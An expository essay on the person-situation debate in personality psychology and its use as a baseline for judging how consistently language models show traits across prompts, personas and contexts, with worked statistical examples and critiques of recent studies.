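# The person-situation debate as a baseline for judging the dispositions of language models

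## What the debate is about and how consistency is measured

The person-situation debate is an argument in psychology, which philosophers later joined, about how much people's behavior depends on stable character traits and how much on their situations. It goes back to the 1920s and grew heated after 1968. It now bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers test the models for dispositions such as fairness and honesty and need something to compare the results with.

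Suppose a model has to divide ten dollars between itself and a stranger. It offers half under one wording of the task and keeps nearly everything under another. One interpretation is that the model has no character and only reacts to wording. Another is that people do this too, and few would conclude that people have no character. To choose between these interpretations, we need to measure how much the choices of people and models change, using the same method for both.

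Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* was the turning point. Personality psychologists had mostly assumed that a conscientious or sociable person would behave that way more or less everywhere. Mischel reviewed the published studies and found that trait questionnaires correlated only weakly with what people did. He concluded that the idea of traits as "broad response dispositions" was "untenable" (quoted in Krahé, 1990, *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*), with intelligence as the one possible exception.

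Mischel's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. By his later account, he was challenging the assumption that personality would show up as a stable ranking of individuals on any given dimension of behaviour. That challenge leaves many other ideas about consistency intact, including the ordinary observation that people resemble themselves from one year to the next.

If Mischel was right about people, then a model whose fairness depends on wording is like us in that respect, and the remaining question is whether wording affects it more easily than it affects us. If people are in fact consistent, the same shift in a model looks like a real difference from people. A company that tests a model's honesty in one setting and then releases it into hundreds of others is relying on the inference Mischel questioned, that behavior in one situation predicts behavior in others.

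### Four meanings of consistency

Much of the debate arose because people used one word for several things. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, complains that participants in the debate often left their meaning unclear, which made it hard to tell what a finding was evidence against. Four claims need to be distinguished.

**Temporal stability** is how similarly an individual acts when the same kind of situation recurs. A child who cheats on an arithmetic test in March and again in May is stable in this sense, regardless of how the child behaves on the playground. Krahé cites a study of how readily people respond to hypnosis, in which scores correlated at .71 over twenty-five years. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1; zero means that one measurement doesn't help predict the other.) Neither side in the debate seriously disputed this kind of stability.

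The debate was about **cross-situational consistency**, which is how far individuals keep their rank order on a behaviour from one kind of situation to another. People can be consistent in this sense even if they act differently in different situations. The textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* (W. W. Norton) points out that nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office. The biggest talker at the party will probably still be the biggest talker in the queue.

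When consistency is measured by correlating people's rankings across situations, one person's score depends on what other people do. Krahé imagines four people, two of whom change dramatically between situations while the other two stay the same. The ranking may well change and the correlation fall, even though half the group was perfectly consistent. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that any particular person was inconsistent.

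**The average level** of a behaviour is what remains after averaging over many situations. Here traits do much better, for a reason that is partly arithmetical. If behaviour in any two single situations correlates at *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between two averages of *k* situations each:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is only .20 and each average covers twenty-five situations, the averages correlate at .86. Weak consistency from one act to the next is therefore compatible with strong consistency in the long run, which resolves much of the debate. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that the situationists are right about momentary behaviour and the defenders of traits are right about long-run trends.

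But averaging has a drawback, which Mischel and Shoda (1995) illustrate with a climate analogy in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but someone who studies only such averages will never learn to forecast the weather.

**A stable pattern of variation** is the kind of consistency a forecaster can use. An individual may behave very differently in different situations but repeat the same differences each time. Mischel and Shoda draw their main evidence from a children's summer camp, where observers recorded an average of 167 hours of behaviour per child over six weeks. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than the others when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way and unremarkable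 when warned.

The researchers then split each child's record into two separate sets of occasions, removed each situation's average effect on the children, and correlated the two profiles. The correlation was .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. The mean across the camp was .47 for verbal aggression and .19 for friendly and helpful talk, so the pattern is real but weak for some behaviours. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, makes a similar point with another data set, in which stability was about .80 for people's average levels and about .30 for their individual patterns.

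One of these claims can be true of a person while another is false. Someone who is generous to friends and mean to strangers every week for forty years is stable over time and follows a firm pattern, but is not broadly generous. A language model can likewise be consistent in one sense but not another, so readers learn little from the claim that a model is inconsistent unless they know which sense the speaker means.

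### Dividing up the variation

Psychologists put the pieces together in a simple additive model:

behaviour = general mean + person + situation + person-by-situation interaction + error

The general mean is the average over all individuals and situations. The person term is how far one individual's average across situations lies above or below the general mean. The situation term is how far one situation's average across individuals lies above or below it. The interaction is the part of an individual's behavior in a particular situation that these three terms don't explain but that recurs, and error is the part that doesn't recur.

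Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, works through an example with anxiety scores. Person 1 scores 9 at funerals and averages 6.7 over three situations. The average for funerals over three people is 7.3, and the general mean is 5.9. The interaction is the score, minus the person's average, minus the situation's average, plus the general mean, which gives 9 − 6.7 − 7.3 + 5.9 = 0.9. Person 1 is therefore a little more anxious at funerals than the person's average and the funeral average would predict. Person 2 scores 5 at funerals and averages 5.7, which gives an interaction of −2.1.

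Two tables of invented data show why we need to distinguish the terms. Each entry is the number of dollars, out of ten, that someone gives away.

| | To a friend | To a colleague | To a stranger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances of each entry from the general mean of 4, which is 60. The three column averages differ from 4 by 3, 0 and −3. The squares of these differences sum to 18, and multiplying by the three entries in each column gives 54, the variation due to the situation. The same calculation on the rows gives 6 for the person. The situation therefore accounts for 90% of the variation, the person for 10%, and interaction for none.

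A strong effect of the situation does not refute traits, because the situation can shift everyone's behavior together without changing the differences between people. In this example, the recipient alone predicts every gift to within a dollar, which a situationist could cite as decisive evidence against traits. But Anna always gives more than Ben, and Ben more than Carla. The correlation between any two columns is 1, so generosity here is as consistent as a trait can be.

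Now the same numbers of dollars in a different arrangement:

| | To a friend | To a colleague | To a stranger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Carla | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every row and every column averages 5, so the person and situation terms are both zero and all the variation is interaction. Nobody is more generous overall than anybody else, and the correlation between any two columns is −.50. An experimenter who compared only the column averages would report that the recipient makes no difference, although each of the three people changes their gift by at least three dollars between any two recipients.

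Because the second table has one observation per cell, only repeating the measurement can separate interaction from error. If Ben gives strangers 8 dollars again next week and the other entries also repeat, the table shows three people with stable, different patterns. If next week's numbers come out in a different order, it shows noise. Krahé notes that many studies of people in situations mixed interaction with error and so overstated the interaction.

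Real data fall between the two tables. Lakey reports that in 22 samples of people who rated their anxiety in various situations, interaction accounted for 17% of the variation, persons for 8% and situations for 7%.

### The intraclass correlation and its limits

The usual summary figure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that lies between individuals:

intraclass correlation = person variance / total variance

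A value of 1 means that all the variation comes from differences between individuals, and 0 means that individuals do not differ in their averages. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites values of .18 to .33 for the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) when people report how they are acting or feeling at a given moment. Most of the variation is therefore within each person, from one moment to another.

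The intraclass correlation in the first table is only .10, despite the perfect rank order, because the absolute-agreement form used above counts variance between situations as part of the total. This can make character look weak. The consistency form leaves that variance out and divides the person variance by the sum of the person, interaction and error variances. For Anna, Ben and Carla in the first table, it equals 1.

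Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and agreement forms, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure means there is a systematic shift between measurements. Readers who see only one intraclass correlation, whether for people or for models, should check which form it is before drawing any conclusion about character.

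The choice of situations matters just as much. Suppose the three recipients had been more alike, so that their column averages were 5, 4 and 3 instead of 7, 4 and 1. The person's share would rise from 10% to 50%, even though Anna would still give one dollar more than Ben, and Ben one dollar more than Carla. Krahé reports a standing criticism of the method, that researchers can largely fix the shares in advance by picking very similar or very varied people and situations.

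Funder objects more generally to using such shares to declare a winner, because persons and situations do not compete for a fixed quantity of importance. When comparing people and models, a percentage from one study therefore means little next to a percentage from another unless both studies used much the same range of situations. It is safer to compare malleability, meaning how many dollars the same change in wording adds to or takes from the gift.

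### Applying the terms to a language model

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. To produce text, the program picks a next piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. At this stage the model only continues the text it is given, so an angry forum thread is likely to lead to another angry post.

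Post-training is further training that turns the model into something like an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies and reinforce replies that human raters or other models score highly. This process produces the assistant's usual manner, its refusals, and whatever tendency it has to propose an even split. Post-training is the obvious place to look for the source of anything resembling a trait, though the text the model was first trained on must contribute too.

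A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a deployer, such as a shop or a bank, gives a language model before the conversation starts. For example, a seller might instruct the model to bargain hard on its behalf. In the additive model, the system prompt and the user's wording are both part of the situation.

A persona is a character that the model acts as, such as a strict judge. It is harder to classify as part of the person or the situation, because a persona that comes from an instruction looks like part of the situation, while one that comes from training looks more like part of the person. What should count as the "person" in a model is therefore open to argument.

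Random sampling has no exact human counterpart. The program usually draws each piece of text by chance, in proportion to its probability, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model offers half the money with probability .6 and keeps most of it with probability .4, whatever the wording, a researcher who collects one answer under each of two wordings will get different answers 48% of the time (2 × .6 × .4) and may report an effect of wording where there is none. In the additive model this variation is error, and researchers can reduce it by asking many times.

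Developers can also reduce the randomness, by lowering a setting called temperature, until the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. The low setting makes repeated answers look stable, but it hides how close the second choice was in probability.

Models are easier than people to test repeatedly. A person asked the same question thirty times remembers the earlier answers and may try to match them, or get bored. A model with no memory feature switched on starts each conversation afresh, so a researcher can collect hundreds of independent answers for every cell of the table and separate interaction from error far more cleanly than studies of people usually can.

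## People measured repeatedly across situations

Psychologists began testing the consistency of character forty years before Mischel's book, starting with honesty. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May ran the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, to measure character in children. They distinguished what a child knows about right and wrong from what the child does. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Hartshorne and May (1927) describe their written tests of knowledge. In one item, they asked whether a youngster who can cheat without getting caught shows more good sense than one who does not cheat. A child could give the approved answer and cheat the next day, and they said at the outset that they did not assume a close link between knowledge and behaviour.

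Hartshorne, May and colleagues put children in a range of settings where it was tempting to cheat or lie, and watched what they did (*Studies in Deceit*, 1928). If honesty were a broad trait, the children who cheated in one setting should have been the ones who cheated in the others, but the overlap was small. Mischel and Shoda cite this study as one that made the search for cross-situational consistency discouraging from the start, along with a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp. Correlations between behavior in different situations have stayed low since then, though above zero.

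In 1968, Mischel reported that trait scores from questionnaires usually correlated between .20 and .30 with behaviour measured in some other way. He suggested calling this correlation the "personality coefficient", in a passage that Funder quotes. Richard Nisbett, a social psychologist, later raised the upper limit to .40. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, so a correlation of .30 leaves 91% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Situationists concluded that the situation must explain most of the rest.

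### Averaging over many acts

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, much as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows.

Suppose that single acts in different situations correlate at .20. Then 20% of the variation between people in any one act comes from something they carry into every situation. The other 80% comes from everything else, such as chance, mood and a person's particular reaction to that kind of situation. Now average twenty acts for each person. The steady 20 units of variance stay as they are, while the other 80 partly cancel out and shrink to 80/20 = 4. The steady part is now 20 units out of 24, or .83. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer:

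(20 × .20) / (1 + 19 × .20) = 4 / 4.8 = .83

This is the expected correlation between two averages of twenty acts each. The correlation between an average of twenty acts and one further act is lower, at .20 / √.24, or .41, because the 80 units of variance from other influences are not averaged out in a single act.

| Acts averaged per person | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one further act |
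|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 20 | .83 | .41 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

The values in the last column never rise above √.20, or about .45, however many acts an observer records. Even perfect knowledge of a person's average would leave four-fifths of the variation in single acts unexplained.

Whether this makes traits useful depends on what one wants to predict. The W. W. Norton chapter gives the example of choosing a roommate or an employee, where it matters how the person will behave over months, not on a particular evening. Averages are good for predicting that, but they are much less help to a shop owner who wonders whether the new cashier will take money from the till tonight.

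The calculation is also valid only if the second batch of situations resembles the first. Twenty observations in a classroom may predict the next twenty there very well, but predict twenty at home much less well.

A reliable average can also reflect a trivial difference. *The personality of U.S. states* applies the same formula to the average personality scores of each state's residents, and notes that a small effect in a large sample produces high reliability. If single acts correlated at only .01, averages of a thousand acts would still correlate at .91. People's ranking would then be very stable, but the differences between them would barely affect how they behaved in any one encounter.

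Real data follow the formula fairly well. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, about 84 per person. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's averages tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations. Some people were more consistent than others, and those who were consistent across one pair of situations tended to be consistent across other pairs.

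More recently, *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* followed students over three school years. Differences between students accounted for a median of about 26% of the variation in their momentary emotions. Averages of each student's reports had a median reliability of .82, which is what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for about thirteen reports per student.

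### Situation effects on the same scale

In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer questioned the other half of the situationist argument. A correlation of .40 is small only relative to something else, and the obvious comparison is with the effects of situations. Funder and Ozer therefore converted the results of famous social psychology experiments into correlations.

The amount of money people received for endorsing a view correlated with their change of attitude at .36, ignoring the sign. Being in a hurry correlated with helping a stranger at .39, and the number of bystanders correlated with helping at .38. Two features of Stanley Milgram's experiments correlated with obedience at .42 and .36. All five correlations come from celebrated studies, and all are close to the ceiling that critics had used to dismiss traits. A later review, cited in the Norton chapter, put the typical situation effect in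 social psychology at .21, with about two-thirds of effects between .06 and .36.

If half of a hundred people score high on some trait and half of the hundred perform some act, a correlation of .40 between the two means that 35 of the 50 high scorers perform the act, compared with 15 of the 50 low scorers. Someone who predicts the act from the trait is right 70% of the time, against 50% by guessing.

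Correlations for situations can be translated the same way. If the two groups of fifty are people in a hurry and people with time to spare, a correlation of about .40 means that roughly 30% of the first group help and 70% of the second. Most of us would call that a dramatic effect, although it accounts for only 16% of the variation. Funder and Ozer therefore showed that traits had been judged by an unfair standard, but they did not show that situations have weak effects.

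It also doesn't settle whether the person or the situation matters more, because these correlations, like shares of variation, depend on the researcher's choices. For example, comparing people in a slight hurry with people in no hurry will give a smaller correlation than if the first group were told they were already late.

Funder also argues from everyday life that if people underestimated situations as badly as textbooks claim, they would often be surprised at how easily a small change in the classroom or the home improves other people's behaviour. He says they are more often surprised at how little a large effort achieves. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it is a fair reason to be cautious about generalising from the experiments that became famous.

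### If this situation, then that behaviour

Epstein's method averages away a person's variation between situations. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright suspected that this variation contained information. Their evidence is the summer-camp study that produced the profiles of Child 9 and Child 28. Much of the work in that study was deciding what counts as a situation.

Earlier studies had sorted behaviour by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking. But a single woodworking session can include teasing, praise and a telling-off. So the researchers asked children and staff to describe other campers, aged 7 to 13, and noted any conditions they added unprompted, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was a child or an adult.

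The researchers chose five situations from these to record: when another child teased or provoked the camper, when another child approached in a friendly way, when an adult warned the camper, when an adult gave the camper a time out, and when an adult praised the camper.

After the researchers removed each situation's average effect, the two halves of the children's records still correlated at .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly talk. If a trait were simply a general level of aggressiveness, the adjusted profiles would be noise and the halves would not match. In a harder test that used only the three unpleasant situations, the correlations were .48 for verbal aggression and .45 for compliance. The correlation for whining fell to .08, and the one for friendly talk, .20, was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

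The evidence for any one child's "if this situation, then that behaviour" profile is thin, because the correlation is calculated from only five pairs of numbers, or three in the harder test. A high correlation for one child, such as the .89 for Child 9, may be partly due to chance, so the averages over all the children are more reliable.

These if-then profiles may explain why people feel more consistent than the correlations suggest. Mischel and Shoda returned to a study in which observers had recorded the conscientiousness of 63 Carleton College students in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who described themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their profiles were fairly stable over time, with a correlation of about .5, while the profiles of students who described themselves as inconsistent hardly repeated at all. People who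 say they always behave like themselves may be noticing that they react to the library the same way each time, rather than that they behave the same way in the library and the dormitory.

Funder worries about where such refinement stops. In his example, Mary is dominant at work but not at home. Then we learn that at home she defers to her husband on dinner but not on money. Each new condition makes the description more accurate but less explanatory, until we say that Mary is dominant in business meetings because she tends to be dominant in business meetings. A broad trait at least lets us make predictions that could be wrong, such as that someone with many friends also likes loud music.

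Mischel and Shoda argue that a feature such as "an adult gives a warning" occurs in many places and activities, so a profile built on it can predict behaviour in an activity nobody has yet observed. But the camp data test this only within one camp and one summer.

### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson started from the same variability but kept the idea of a broad trait. He used experience sampling, in which researchers repeatedly ask people during their daily lives how they are behaving or feeling. In studies by Fleeson and Gallagher, which *How Stable, Really?* summarises, participants rated their behaviour over the previous half hour. Behaviour varied more within each person than between people, and "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states". A shy person, for example, has many talkative half hours. Each person's average was nonetheless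 stable, and people who scored higher on a trait questionnaire generally showed more of the corresponding behaviour.

Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed this into Whole Trait Theory, which defines a trait as the whole distribution of a person's momentary states, including its centre, width and shape. Two people may be equally sociable on average even if one is moderately sociable all day and the other alternates between silence and exuberance. The second half of the theory explains these changes through people's goals and how they interpret what is happening to them.

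The first half of the theory fits the data well, partly because it is close to a description of them. It doesn't predict which state will come next. Predicting that requires the second half, which involves goals and interpretations, and these are much harder to measure than behaviour.

Questionnaire scores are also less closely related to these distributions than the word "trait" suggests. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports that earlier studies of younger people found correlations of .18 to .56 between a trait questionnaire and the average of repeated daily measurements. Averaging makes the behavioural measure reliable, but people's general descriptions of themselves still match it only moderately.

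The share of variation that lies between people differs from study to study. *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality States?* followed more than 900 people for six days and found shares from .16 for extraversion to .26 for neuroticism and agreeableness. The shares were higher in the laboratory study by Bauditz and colleagues, from .29 for extraversion to .56 for agreeableness. In that study, 186 students met online in small groups once a week for six weeks, and research assistants followed a fixed protocol. Such uniform situations are enough to raise the between-person share. The two studies also used different questionnaires, so the difference in situations does not explain the whole gap.

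Some of the remaining variation is noise from a very short questionnaire rather than real change in the person. Participants in the laboratory study answered only two questions per trait on each occasion. The internal consistency of the answers within persons, meaning how far questions on the same trait moved together from one occasion to the next, ranged from .71 for extraversion down to .41 for agreeableness.

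### A large study of Reddit users

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure the same thing from what people write online. Their dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users. Each user's three posts come from different communities, such as one about personal finance and one about relationships. The researchers scored every post on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. They report that 26–28% of the variation lies between people and 72–74% within them.

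This is much weaker support for the experience-sampling results than it appears, even though it comes from a larger group of people and uses no self-report.

Two methods scored the users from their posts alone, without questioning them or observing what they did. One counted words from emotional and social dictionaries, and the other used the language model GPT-4o to pick out psychological patterns in the text. In both, GPT-4o then filled in the questionnaires as if it had written the post. Although the methods shared this last step, their scores on the same scale correlated at only .06 on average.

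The researchers answer that the two methods agree much better on the pattern of a post's scores across all 26 scales, with a correlation of .71. But this correlation can be high simply because both methods score nearly everyone higher on kindness than on gambling. The paper's formula appears to use the raw scores, which would inflate the correlation in this way. Agreement of this kind does not show how one user differs from another.

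Another problem is that chance alone could produce a figure close to 26%. Even if users did not differ at all, their three-post averages would differ by chance, with a variance one-third as large as that of single posts. A standard intraclass correlation subtracts this chance variation. Harry and colleagues indicate in their limitations that their estimates still include it, and for this reason they call 26% a likely upper bound. But a calculation that leaves it in would return (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = .25 from pure noise, and all 26 scales came out between .25 and .31. Harry and colleagues treat this evenness as a sign that they are not measuring noise, but pure noise would also produce it.

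Another of their results has the same weakness. They sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users had posts in at least two. Sorting posts at random into six equal groups would give 97.2%.

Posts in a community about suicide scored higher on neuroticism under both methods, as the researchers had predicted, so the scores are not pure noise. The difference may reflect the topic as much as the writer's state of mind. Each user wrote only one post per community, so the researchers can't separate a stable personal reaction to a context from error. The figure for human variability has to come from the experience-sampling studies, which measured each person many more times.

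### Stability over years

People can keep their places relative to one another for decades despite this momentary variation. *Beyond stability* (1992) estimates "true" stability from one year to the next, the correlation after correcting for measurement error, at .98 for self-rated extraversion and neuroticism, .995 for intelligence and .93 for people's opinions of themselves and their lives. If the losses compound, a yearly .98 becomes .82 after ten years and .60 after twenty-five. Children are less stable, and tests in infancy have rarely predicted preschool IQ with a correlation above .30.

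The personality figures come from people rating themselves, and people's self-image may well be steadier than their behavior. The figures support the claim that adults' general tendencies last, but they are not evidence that someone honest in one setting will be honest in another.

The best guide to a person's next act is still the arithmetic of single acts and averages. If single acts correlate at .20 and a person behaves one standard deviation more honestly than average on one occasion, the best guess for the next occasion is only .20 of a standard deviation above average. If the person had averaged that level over twenty varied occasions, the best guess would be .83 of a standard deviation above average. Even then, the next act would vary around that guess about nine-tenths as much as single acts vary across the whole population. Noting which occasions brought out the honesty should make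 the guess somewhat more precise, if honesty has if-then profiles as repeatable as those for aggression and compliance at the camp.

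## Language models measured repeatedly across prompts and contexts

Researchers have begun to measure language models the way psychologists measured people, by asking the same thing many times under different conditions and working out where the variation comes from. They have to choose what counts as an individual, which is obvious when studying people. Some treat each model as an individual, while others treat each persona as one.

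### Answers to the same questionnaire

The simplest test is to give a model the same questionnaire repeatedly. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues did this with more than twenty models in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, part of a project called PERSIST, which they presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They used a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits and a 27-item one on manipulativeness, grandiosity and callousness, both answered on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked the questions one at a time within a single conversation, in 250 random orders, and set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation in the answers.

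Changing the order of the questions changed the models' answers. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had standard deviations above 0.3 points on individual questions. The researchers suggest that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour.

That seems too strong. A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A Big Five score averages about nine questions, which would reduce 0.3 to 0.1 if the deviations were independent. They may well not be, because an early answer can shift later ones in the same direction, and Tosato and colleagues report that reordering the questions alone can shift trait scores considerably. But they did not give people the shuffled questionnaires, so their results can't show that models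 are less stable than people.

Question order matters only because the model can see its earlier answers. The researchers found that asking questions within one conversation, rather than separately, made models under 50 billion parameters more variable and the four largest models less variable. Rewording the questions made the four largest models more variable and had no clear effect on the small ones.

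The researchers also replaced items that make little sense for a model, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before, so odd questions do not explain the instability.

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering generally varied more from run to run than the same or similar models answering directly, although they usually assigned a higher probability to each answer they gave. The researchers attribute this to a model producing a different justification each time and following it to a different answer. If so, a high probability for one answer is poor evidence that the next run will give the same answer.

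Nineteen of the 23 models compared by size had fewer than 50 billion parameters, and newer versions have replaced nearly all of them. The trend with size suggests that today's models are steadier, but the reasoning result suggests they are less steady.

### Imagined places and life events

Shuffling questions changes the situation very little. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried stronger changes. They told models to imagine being in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or having just gone through one of six life events, such as marriage or job loss. The models then filled in a questionnaire that scores each Big Five trait up to 60. They tested four models and two agent systems, which are programs that wrap a model in extra instructions and software so it can carry out multi-step tasks.

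Personality scores barely changed over five trials without an imagined situation, but sometimes changed a lot when the prompt included one. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to imagine a divorce, its extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6.

The conscientiousness score of the agent system AutoGen fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places. AutoGen was running GPT-4o-mini, whose score when tested alone typically fell by about 2 points in the places where it dropped. The surrounding software seems to have made the model several times more sensitive to its situation, so we may learn little about a product by testing only the bare model it is built on.

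A model has no spouse or job, so telling it to answer in light of a recent divorce comes close to asking how a divorced person would answer. A large shift in its answers may only mean that it followed the suggestion. The human figures in the comparison, by contrast, come from people who had been through such events.

Yu and colleagues conclude that life events often move models' scores ten times as much as people's. They also call the human comparison qualitative, and their tables don't support even a rough ratio because the numbers are evidently not all on one scale. The human coefficients for places (.32 to .80) are larger than those of all four models (.02 to .08). Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient for divorce is .071, close to the human .051, although the text reports that its neuroticism score rose by more than 14 points.

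The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities. An imagined divorce raised its neuroticism score by up to 6.2 points when the preset was low and lowered it by 2.7 when the preset was high. They take this as evidence that the preset personality controls how the model reacts. A simpler explanation is that the presets had already put the scores at about 14 and 55 out of 60, so they had room to move mainly towards the middle.

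### What distinguishes one model from another

A reaction to divorce that models share is not evidence of individuality, since they may all have learned it from the same books. To find individuality, a researcher has to separate what all models do from what one model consistently does differently from the others.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did this on a very large scale. They had ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rate 107,083 words on 14 scales such as pleasantness, concreteness and morality. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. They then used the additive model with words in the place of situations:

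rating = general mean + word + model + model-by-word interaction + error

The word term is the differences between words that are shared across the models' ratings, such as "funeral" being rated less pleasant than "picnic". The model term is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low. The interaction is a model's consistent departure, on a particular word, from the rating those two terms predict. The five repetitions let the researchers distinguish this departure from error.

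On average, the shared view of the words accounted for 32.1% of the variation and the interaction for 16.9%. The other 51% was a mixture of general leanings and chance. The researchers simulated data with no interaction and ran the same analysis a hundred times to see how much interaction could appear by chance. The interaction's share stayed below 0.033%.

A model's deviations on 13 of the scales also predicted its deviations on the fourteenth, explaining 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variation as other models' deviations did.

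This is good evidence that models have stable individual patterns, similar to the if-then profiles of the children at the summer camp. The 16.9% is close to the 17% that Lakey reports for interaction in people's anxiety ratings, but the two figures can't be meaningfully compared because the words and the anxious situations do not cover a comparable range.

The interaction was smallest for pleasantness, at 4.8%, and largest for how masculine or feminine a word seems, at 34.0%. These figures describe word ratings rather than conduct. A model that gives "engineer" an unusual gender rating may or may not treat job applicants unusually. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns predict behaviour and whether they persist when the words appear in context.

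### Personas and plastic bottles

Two studies from overlapping teams broke down the variation in longer pieces of writing by source, and their estimates of how much the choice of model matters differ sharply.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models to list uses for a plastic bottle. Each model received each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times. Some versions changed the approach, for example by telling the model to act as a highly creative person, and others only changed the phrasing or added typos. An automatic scorer rated originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas.

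Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, told seven models to act as a person with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave them no persona. They wrote each persona in three equivalent ways and ran each combination about 50 times. The models filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36 and wrote a first-person account of a working day. Three language models then rated each account using the observer's version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona.

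| Source of variation | ADHD, self-rated | ADHD, rated from the account | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | 92.3% | 89.5% | – | – |
| Version of the prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | in the last row | in the last row | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 6.8% | 7.2% | 10.6% | 33.7% |

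The model accounts for about half of the variation in one column and almost none in another, mostly because of what the researchers varied. The personas described ADHD symptoms, from almost none to severe, and the questionnaire then asked about ADHD symptoms. If seven actors filled in the questionnaire in character, first as a very distracted person and then as a very organised one, nearly all the variation would come from the roles, but this wouldn't mean that the actors had no personalities. The 92.3% is mostly evidence that the models followed the instruction.

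The bottle prompts left the models more freedom, with no particular number of ideas to aim for, and the models differed a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro's ideas were the most original on average, but it listed only about 14 per answer, the fewest of any model. These results measure what the models did rather than how they described themselves, but they come from one task with one object, so they don't show whether a model that is inventive about bottles is inventive about anything else.

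The 0.5% for the version of the prompt in the persona study also understates how much the version mattered for particular personas. For the moderate persona, models scored 21.1 when the prompt described the symptoms in sentences and 15.1 when it gave them as numbers on a scale, a difference of 6 points out of 36. For the high persona, the difference was about 2 points in the opposite direction. Averaging over the personas partly cancels these opposite effects, as in the second table of gifts by Anna, Ben and Carla.

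The accounts of a working day are better evidence than the questionnaires because the models had to show symptoms rather than just report them. Five psychologists rated 20 of the accounts, and their average ratings agreed closely with the language models' ratings (an intraclass correlation of .95). But without a persona, the models gave themselves an average ADHD score of 14.7, while the raters found almost no symptoms in their accounts and scored them 2.2.

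In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the models talk with a neutral partner for 18 turns and found another gap of this kind. Models with the high persona kept describing themselves as severely distractible, and their self-rated score rose by 0.2 points from turn 6 to turn 18. Their writing became less distractible over the same turns, and the raters' score for it fell by 3.5 points. The drop was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

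### Whether questionnaire scores predict choices

*The Personality Illusion*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compares 18 models' self-reports on personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks taken from psychology. Post-training made the self-reports more stable and more socially desirable, but the self-reports rarely predicted behaviour. When they did, the relationship was often the opposite of the one found in people. Instructing a model to have a certain personality changed its self-reports much more than its behaviour.

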